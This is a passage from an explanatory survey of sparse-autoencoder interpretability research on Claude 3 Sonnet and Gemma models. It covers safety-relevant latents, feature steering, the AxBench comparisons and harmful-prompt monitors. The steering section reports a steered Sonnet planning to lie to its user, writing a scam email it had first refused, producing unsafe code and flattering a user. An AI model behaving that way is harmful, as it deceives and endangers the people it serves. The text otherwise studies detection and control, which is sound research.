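The bridge latent also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAEs were trained only on text. A latent for security flaws in code fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and one for software backdoors fired on hidden cameras and on jewellery with a USB drive inside. This is good evidence that Sonnet uses the same directions for text and images, because nothing in the SAEs' training would by itself have made latents respond to the same concept in both. It is harder to judge how often this happens, because the researchers collected the images by hand and some latents fired strongly on all sorts of images. The team had to filter these latents out by comparing with an unrelated picture.

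A latent that responds to a concept may play no part in the model's computation. To test whether latents do play a part, the researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and turned off one active latent at a time. They measured how much each removal reduced the model's preference for Sacramento, the correct answer, over Albany. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are concepts a person would use to work out the answer.

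Looking for the most active latents would have missed these, since the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activity and the California latent 97th. Across this example and another, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12. A quicker estimate of that effect, which multiplies the latent's activity by the slope of the output with respect to that latent, had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual effect. The researchers call the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the most important latents concerned only the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened in other layers.

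### Which concepts get a latent

Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. To search for a concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase that mentioned it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet write a description of each latent. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

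They repeated the search with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how common it was in the training text, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. So the SAE with 12 million live latents has about a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens.

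The long-tailed synthetic data had shown the same pattern. The rule for Sonnet concerns single words that are easy to count, and the count has errors because, for example, "lead" is a verb as well as an element. Because the SAE and Sonnet had very similar training data, the rule also doesn't show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because the SAE had few examples of it or because Sonnet did and so represents it weakly. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE without a latent for New York City could still specify it with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State.

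The rule gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for full coverage. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn from, the training data must also grow 80-fold, so compute grows about 7,000-fold. With the slower growth in training tokens that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the factor would be closer to 1,500. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They thought that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, which they called untenable without more efficient methods.

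### Safety-relevant latents

Anthropic wanted to use SAEs partly to check models for dangerous behaviour, and its researchers searched for latents that might help. They usually wrote a prompt about a topic, looked at which latents fired, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They found latents for flaws in code, racism, sycophantic praise, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, manipulation, and people hiding their strength until the right moment. They also found that when Sonnet began to refuse a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse.

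Templeton and colleagues warn several times against over-interpreting these latents. They distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world." Sonnet was trained on many stories about traitors, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be surprising if it had no representation of deception. The important question is when such a latent fires, which the researchers only begin to study. By their own assessment, their results do not show that any of the latents is useful for safety.

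The names of the latents add to the risk. One latent appears in the main text under the heading "treacherous turns", a term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. An appendix describes the same latent as representing people who reveal their true goals after a triggering event. The text that activates it most includes complaints about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition and about websites that add advertisements once they dominate their market. The appendix's description fits these examples much better and is less alarming.

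The same caution applies to latents that fire when someone asks Sonnet about itself. Templeton and colleagues used questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and removed the latents that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, robots, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and people who say they are fine without meaning it. These could reflect how Sonnet represents its role as an assistant. But a model about to explain that it has no emotions also needs to represent emotions, and one about to say it is harmless may need to represent harmful AI, so the activations alone do not favour either explanation.

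### Gemma Scope

In 2024, researchers outside the large companies could look at some of these latents but not experiment on them. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website that displays the GPT-4 latents. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to give outsiders SAEs for every layer of a stronger model, so that people could follow a computation from start to finish.

Training one SAE takes relatively little compute. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. Google DeepMind needed far more compute in total because it trained SAEs of several sizes and sparsity levels at three places in every layer. It released over 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity level, and training them used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had needed for GPT-3, its 2020 large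 language model.

The activations for Gemma Scope were hard to store. Those for 8 billion tokens at a single place in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, or 200 times as much. Keeping them on disk was still at least ten times cheaper than running Gemma again for each new SAE. The disks also had to be fast, because SAEs are small and process data quickly. Training one on the 9B model required more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

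*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second set, which Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse latents, dates the release to December 2025 on its page *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). By then the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
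|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Layers | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | All |
| Places in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same |
| Latents per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million |
| SAEs for the chat version | Three layers of the 9-billion model | A counterpart for every SAE |
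| Other tools | One set of transcoders | Transcoders on every layer, and two kinds of multi-layer model |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

The licence lets anyone use, change and share the SAEs, including commercially, if they give credit.

The second release uses several remedies from smaller experiments. Its SAEs use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, which had reduced absorption, and an extra penalty on latents that fire too often. For a few SAEs, the researchers added a final phase of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. That should help with features that affect those predictions but have short vectors, like the ones for repeated names that SAEs on GPT-2 small missed. The chat SAEs start from those for the base model and continue training on Gemma's replies to real users' prompts, whereas the Sonnet SAEs were not trained on conversations.

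The new tools are mostly for tracing computations. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. If the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct connection between latents in two transcoders is linear, which makes it much easier to calculate how one latent affects another. The multi-layer models address cross-layer superposition. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers, four in this case, so a single latent can represent a feature spread across all four. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the computations of the MLP layers.

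Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because a latent in one layer can write to all the later ones, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues built them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They reduced the compute needed by starting from the latents of trained single-layer SAEs. At first this produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and, for each latent they picked, excluding the most similar one in each later layer.

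Outside researchers soon used the first Gemma Scope release. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of its SAEs, across many layers and sizes, which was far more convincing than finding it in one SAE of their own would have been. Outsiders could not have run this test on Anthropic's or OpenAI's SAEs. Researchers have already used Gemma Scope 2 to study other questions, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs that differ only in their random seed, so anyone can check whether a latent appears in every training run or only in one.

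### Repeating the earlier tests

Feature splitting happened in Sonnet much as it had in the one-layer transformer. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Larger SAEs also had latents with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group for earthquakes.

Researchers could not measure how well an SAE recovered a model's true features, because they had no list of those features. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality either. The closest substitute was a set of 61 classification tasks that Gao and colleagues assembled, covering properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best one. This resembles the coverage score for chess and Othello, but it tests for properties of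 text instead of pieces on a board. The GPT-4 SAEs scored better than the separate coordinates of the residual stream, and their scores improved during training even though the training did not use the labels. But the coordinates are a weak baseline, and Gao and colleagues call the score noisy and say it depends on strong assumptions about which features a model ought to have.

The experiments on Sonnet also lacked the shuffled-weights control used in the one-layer study. This makes it hard to know how many of the latents reflect what Sonnet learned, since regularities in the text could produce some of them even with shuffled weights.

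The largest gap in the testing was in finding cases where a latent should fire but doesn't. Templeton and colleagues could collect the text on which a latent fired and check it against the description. The reverse test required an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and they found no rigorous way to produce one on a large scale. The Wikipedia sentences about the bridge were only a basic check. The latent for words starting with S that failed to fire on "short" would have passed all their specificity tests, because every word it did fire on started with S.

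## Steering with features: Golden Gate Claude and the social bias experiments

The text that activates a latent shows what the latent responds to, but not how it affects the model's output. To test that, researchers steer the model by setting the latent to a chosen value, then see what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues did this with latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, mainly to check their interpretations. Steering could also be used to change a model's behavior, for example to make it less biased without retraining, but then it has to be compared with simpler methods such as a well-written prompt.

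### Clamping a latent

To clamp a latent, the researcher encodes the activation $a$, replaces the latent's value $f_i$ with a chosen value $c$, decodes, and adds back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a single latent, this comes to

$$a' = a + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction.

Templeton and colleagues express $c$ as a multiple of the latent's highest value on the SAE's training data. Suppose this maximum is 5 and the latent's value on the current token is 1. Clamping the latent to ten times its maximum sets it to 50, so the edit adds 49 times the decoder direction. Clamping it to minus twice its maximum sets it to −10, so the edit subtracts 11 times the decoder direction, even though the encoder never outputs a negative value.

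Some researchers instead add the same multiple of the direction to every token. At high strengths, this differs little from clamping. In the example, clamping to ten times the maximum adds 50 times the direction where the latent is inactive and 45 times where it is already at its maximum. The methods differ more at low strengths, since clamping to the maximum adds 5 times the direction where the latent is inactive and nothing where it is already at its maximum.

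Templeton and colleagues applied the edit at every token, including those in the user's message. They usually had to clamp latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They suspect such large values are necessary because a latent normally fires together with several related ones, while clamping changes only one. At about 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

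### Effects on Claude 3 Sonnet

Many of the edits had striking effects that matched the latents' descriptions:

| Latent | Clamped to (× maximum) | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 | Reported an error in a correct program |
| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the output a faulty program would have had without the fault |
| Addition | 5 | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
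| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a buffer one byte too short |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 after refusing to without steering |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2 | Called itself a person |

In one case, steering made Sonnet's answer more honest. When a user asked it to forget a word, Sonnet replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its context. Templeton and colleagues looked at the latents active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and replied that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. They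 had not planned to look for internal conflict, and they consider this kind of discovery a main advantage of SAEs over methods that need a concept in advance.

These results are decent causal evidence. The researchers had interpreted the latents from the text that activates them, then steered in contexts where they were inactive, so the effects could easily have failed to match those interpretations. But the researchers selected the examples and chose a steering strength separately for each one, and some examples depended on the wording of the prompt. For example, clamping the code-error latent to a negative value could make Sonnet rewrite a faulty program correctly, but only with an extra Python prompt at the end of the input.

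The effects of setting a latent to five or ten times its maximum may also differ from its effects at normal strength. Turning off latents that are already active, as in the Kobe Bryant example, is better evidence of their ordinary role. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for writing it. They similarly warn that this does not mean Sonnet would write such things when operating normally.

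In seven cases where steering with a latent had worked, the researchers also tried steering with a difference vector built from one or two examples, a kind of vector they had been unable to interpret. It worked about as well as the latent in two cases and not usefully in the other five. This comparison favours the SAE because the researchers chose cases where the latent had succeeded and used almost no data to build the alternative.

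### The public demonstration

In May 2024, the same week the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's post announcing the demonstration, gives some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

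In his post *Golden Gate Claude*, Simon Willison (2024) describes asking the model for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a gallon of seawater and a box of baked bricks from the bridge, and one step required a hot air balloon or helicopter. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

Anthropic presented the demonstration as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, in contrast to a prompt that tells the model to play a part or to finetuning, which changes the weights through further training. The edit is precise in that it moves the activation along one known direction, but its effect on behaviour was imprecise, since it put the bridge into answers where nobody wanted it and ruined the recipe.

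The demonstration showed that the effect held up on questions from the public as well as on the researchers' own prompts. Anthropic published no comparison with a prompt or with a vector computed from labelled text about the bridge, so it is unclear whether an SAE was necessary. It is also much easier to make a model keep bringing up a landmark than to make a useful change without affecting its other behaviour.

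### The social bias study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could make a useful change of this kind. Esin Durmus and her co-authors took 29 latents from Sonnet's largest SAE, most of them related to social bias or politics. These included ageism, gender stereotypes, racism, disability, left-wing politics, opposition to abortion, neutrality and balanced views, and a few less obvious ones, such as Asian food.

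The researchers tested all 29 features on two capability benchmarks, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. For bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes in nine areas, such as age, religion and physical appearance. They also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Sonnet answered each question ten times, and the researchers used the share of answers that chose each option to estimate that option's probability.

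They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Steering had relatively little effect on accuracy between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. To their surprise, this range was the same for all 29 latents on MMLU and for most of them on PubMedQA. The units seem to match those of the earlier paper. If they do, clamping the bridge latent to ten times its maximum was far outside this range.

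Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of the loss. Sonnet had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, its completions used both "he" and "she". With a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" at a factor of 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At a factor of 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about the shortage of male elementary school teachers.

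Within the safe range, many latents did what their labels suggested. Raising the factor of the anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and doing the same with the latent for left-wing politics reduced that share by 47 points. The left-wing latent also lowered the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. A latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split.

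Other effects were harder to predict. The gender bias awareness latent increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% over the same range and age bias by 13%, although it does not necessarily fire on text about age. On the immigration questions, the anti-abortion latent raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the latent for immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9 points. The political neutrality latent raised them by 24 points, perhaps by moving Sonnet towards an even split here too.

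The most encouraging result was that turning up either of two latents, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ areas. Raising the multiple-perspectives latent from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality latent slightly reduced accuracy. BBQ lets a model answer that the text doesn't give enough information, so making a model more cautious in general could lower its bias score, but could also reduce its accuracy on questions it has enough information to answer.

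Durmus and colleagues didn't compare the latents with other steering vectors, but they did try prompts. They told Sonnet to hold one of five views on abortion and measured its answers on both political topics:

| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
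| Mixed feelings | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

Prompting moved the abortion answers by up to 70 points, more than any of the highlighted latents did. Switching from a general supporter to a general opponent of abortion in the prompt also raised anti-immigration answers by 35 points, more than the anti-abortion latent did, so the latent's effect on immigration looks less like a fault in the SAE. Sonnet probably learned from its training text that these opinions tend to go together, and any method that pushes it towards one may push it towards the other.

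The study covers 29 of the SAE's millions of latents and uses only multiple-choice questions. Testing 29 latents against 11 kinds of bias gave 319 effects, and the estimates from ten samples per question are noisy, so some of the smaller surprises could be due to chance, though the large ones probably are not. Anthropic concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone who wants to deploy a steered model should test it carefully first.

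### Why firing does not predict effect

A latent fires according to its encoder direction, but steering adds its decoder direction. Training links the two only through reconstruction, so the decoder direction should resemble something present in the activation when the latent fires. The usual loss does not measure how later layers use that direction. A description based on when the latent fires is therefore a guess about the effect of steering with it, and the researchers found no inherent reason for the guess to be right.

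A latent's description also gives its topic but not its stance on that topic. Steering with a latent that fires on discussions of gender bias could make a model more careful about gender, or it could just make the model mention gender more often. The latter seems to have happened in the nurse example, and a benchmark that looks for stereotypes would count that as more bias.

Some latents mainly record what the model has just read. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "primary". When this latent was turned up to high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school" instead of "primary", as though the previous word had been "primary". The interpretation of the latent was correct, but a person who steered with it would still have got the wrong word. A latent for "contact" similarly produced "lenses".

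To see how common this is, Arad and colleagues took 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first found the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output step, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens the latent fires on most strongly that appear among those 20. The output score measures whether turning the latent up really does make one of the 20 likely. It uses a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and multiplies the probability of the best-ranked token by

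$$1 - \frac{\text{its rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}$$

Because the vocabulary is large, this factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score nearly equals the token's probability. A latent for "hair" in layer 22 scored 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have low input scores and high output scores, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, so people who choose a latent because the words that activate it form a clear pattern will often pick one that is poor for steering. The low scores in the middle layers, where Anthropic's SAEs for Sonnet were applied, are harder to interpret because both scores depend on single tokens. A latent for sycophancy,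 for example, might strongly affect a whole answer without making any particular word likely.

Strong steering also causes problems, because an activation pushed along one direction to several times its normal range may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Anthropic suggests alternatives such as rescaling latents that are already active, or steering with one latent only when another is active. It also notes that its edit changed how Sonnet processed the question, and that applying the edit only to the answer would make the results easier to interpret.

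### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other methods, which the bias study had not done. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Every concept was the automatic label of a Gemma Scope latent, so there was always an SAE latent to try. To steer with the SAE, the researchers added that latent's decoder direction to the activations.

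Most of the competing methods learned from 144 short examples, half of which expressed the concept. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote that half for less than a cent per concept. Difference-in-means steers with the difference between the average activations on the two halves. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that take little compute. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

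A language-model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. An answer with 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets $3/(\tfrac12+1+1) = 1.2$. Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe would score well on the concept and badly on the instruction. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

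| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Concepts on which it beats the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43.0% |

The scores are averages over the two layers, and ties count as half a win. Full finetuning scored 0.68, but the researchers only had the resources to test it on the smaller model with 20 concepts.

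Prompting won by a wide margin, and its lead was greater on the larger model. The SAE scored about the same on both models. It lost more narrowly to difference-in-means, the method most like it. Most of that gap came from the earlier layer of each model. In the last layer tested, difference-in-means scored 0.158 and the SAE scored 0.140.

The ranking also shows that how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it can produce it. Linear probes, among the best methods for detection, were among the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAE's detection score (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.695 to 0.917, but its average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

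Whether AxBench is fair to SAEs is debatable. It takes its concepts from latents' labels, which should favour SAEs, but if a label is wrong, AxBench tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this explains part of the poor result. Labels based on what activates a latent would also miss any difference between that and the latent's effect on the output. But someone who looks up a latent on Neuronpedia and steers with it faces the same problem, so AxBench gives a realistic estimate of how well that person would do.

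### Choosing latents by their effects

If the problem is bad selection, a better way to select latents should raise the scores. Arad and colleagues tested this by repeating the AxBench experiment on Gemma 2 9B and keeping only latents with a high output score, which takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples. The table sets their results beside those from AxBench:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
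|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is real but smaller than they claim. Before they selected anything, their scores were already much higher than those in AxBench, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. In layer 31, this unexplained difference accounts for three quarters of the gain. Compared with their own baseline, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might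 also have gone up.

Discarding latents with low output scores also discards their concepts, because each latent in the test came with its own. The higher average therefore covers only the concepts that SAEs can steer towards, while the other methods were tested on all of them. In Arad and colleagues' random sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can take a high output score as a useful sign that a latent will work, but a low score leaves them without a method unless they can find another latent.

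Another of their tests is partly circular. They counted appearances of the latent's 20 top tokens in the steered text, and the count rose from about 0.5 per text to more than 1.1 when they kept only latents with output scores above 0.9. The output score measures whether steering promotes those same tokens, so it was nearly guaranteed to be related to the count. The AxBench test avoids this problem because its judge checks for the labelled concept.

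Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used labelled data both to pick latents and to write new labels for them, and report that SAEs then came close to LoRA's score. This supports the view that bad labels and bad selection caused much of SAEs' original failure on AxBench. But LoRA was well behind prompting on the larger model in AxBench, and using labelled data gives up some of the SAE's main advantage, that it doesn't need any.

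*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) criticises the common shortcut of ranking latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several tasks, this did not pick the best set of latents. Latents whose directions were similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that feature splitting had spread the concept over several latents, some of which a ranking can miss.

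Even relevant latents may need impractically strong steering. *Look Before You Steer*, also from 2026, started with the 300 latents most specific to a task, dropped those with almost no effect on the output, and tested the rest at coefficients of up to 20. In a 9-billion-parameter model, only 2.7% of latents in layer 20 needed more than the strongest setting, compared with 46% in layer 36. Arad and colleagues had found that later layers contain more latents suited to steering. The two results are compatible if later latents have clearer effects but need stronger steering. Arad and colleagues' method could hide that need because it scales each edit to the size of the activations.

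### Refusal and unlearning

Safety researchers have tried steering models to refuse harmful requests more reliably. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified latents connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, but it also refused more harmless requests and did worse on general benchmarks. The researchers saw the same kind of trade-off in Anthropic's bias study, which appeared at about the same time.

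This side effect is not surprising when the edit applies to every token of every conversation. A refusal latent that normally fires on a small share of requests is then always on, so the model answers ordinary questions in a state it would usually enter only for harmful ones. Wu and colleagues mention a more favourable result on a much narrower task, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. A team led by Adam Karvonen found that no other method it tried on this task beat SAEs on both success and side effects.

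Unlearning is harder because it aims to remove knowledge, not just change how a model responds. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Editing a single latent for a biological topic could make the models fail some of the questions, with little effect outside biology. Covering more topics required editing several latents at once, which had side effects at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method.

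Setting the latents to zero did not work, so the researchers had to clamp them to negative values. One likely reason is that zeroing a latent removes only that latent's contribution. The same information can remain in related latents and in the reconstruction error, which a careful edit adds back. A negative value also counteracts this remaining information, but it moves the activation into a range the model does not normally produce.

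## Detecting harmful requests: Google DeepMind's test and its decision

Steering with refusal latents also made Phi-3 Mini refuse harmless requests more often. A monitor avoids this side effect because it reads the activations without changing them and flags prompts that look harmful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs would make such a monitor more reliable. Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2025, together with the team's decision to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs.

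### Why a sparse probe might transfer better

The team had worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and still could not tell how good they were, so it looked for a task that people could score without reference to interpretability. The team thought that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as working out whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. The task also had to matter to other people and be one where SAEs might have an advantage. The team chose detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data.

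Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal, all of which a probe can learn from its training examples. Noise exists only in those examples and matters little when there are enough of them. A spurious correlation holds throughout one dataset but not elsewhere. For example, only the harmless prompts in an early version of the team's data contained questions, so a probe could have learned that a question mark means a prompt is harmless. True signal also holds in new data.

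A linear probe on the full activation has thousands of weights, so it can pick up more faint spurious correlations than a probe limited to a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and the typical language of jailbreaks, and that the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A sparse probe would then select the relevant latents and leave out the rest. It might do no better than an ordinary probe on familiar data, but its performance should drop less on unfamiliar data.

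### The data

Each label recorded whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model refused, so a harmful prompt that got past the model's safety training still counted as harmful.

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca | Prompts that only look toxic, and internal chat data |
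| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words in the text; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of harmful requests, and Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions. Most of the jailbreaks were role-play prompts, and one added a string of characters that an automated search had found. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

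The harmless rewordings kept the text of a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a word count, so a probe that responded only to dangerous words would raise false alarms. Because the test set combined new sources, new jailbreaks and new rewordings, a probe could not do well just by memorising the training formats.

### The probes

The team got its most reliable results from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It combined the values for many tokens into one score per prompt. Taking each value's maximum across the prompt generally worked best, but using only the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues think the marker works well because the model naturally gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness there.

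With $a$ for the activation, $f_i$ for the value of latent $i$ and $K$ for a chosen set of $k$ latents, the main two probes compute

$$s_{\text{linear}} = w\cdot a + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i\in K}\beta_i f_i + b$$

The team tried $k = 1$ and values from 2 to 50. To choose the latents, it ranked them by the difference between their average values on harmful and harmless training prompts. It also tried training a classifier with an L1 penalty, keeping roughly $k$ of the latents that classifier used, and training again on those latents without the penalty. Both methods gave similar results.

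The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and two harmless ones score 5 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

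### Sparse probes transferred worse

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The team had expected it to do poorly on a concept as complex as harmful intent, and its success surprised them as much as the SAEs' failure did.

No single latent could fit even the training set well. Using $k = 5$ latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and with about 20 the sparse probe could fit the training set and did well on new prompts from the same sources. The sparse probe did noticeably worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped. The team had predicted the opposite.

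Using so few latents was not the only problem. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat a$ in place of the original activation. Such a probe can use every active latent, because

$$w\cdot\hat a = \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,f_i + \text{constant}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If it scores worse than a probe on the original activation, the reconstruction must have lost something useful. The table gives the drop in AUROC:

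| Source of the reconstruction | Training set | New prompts, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

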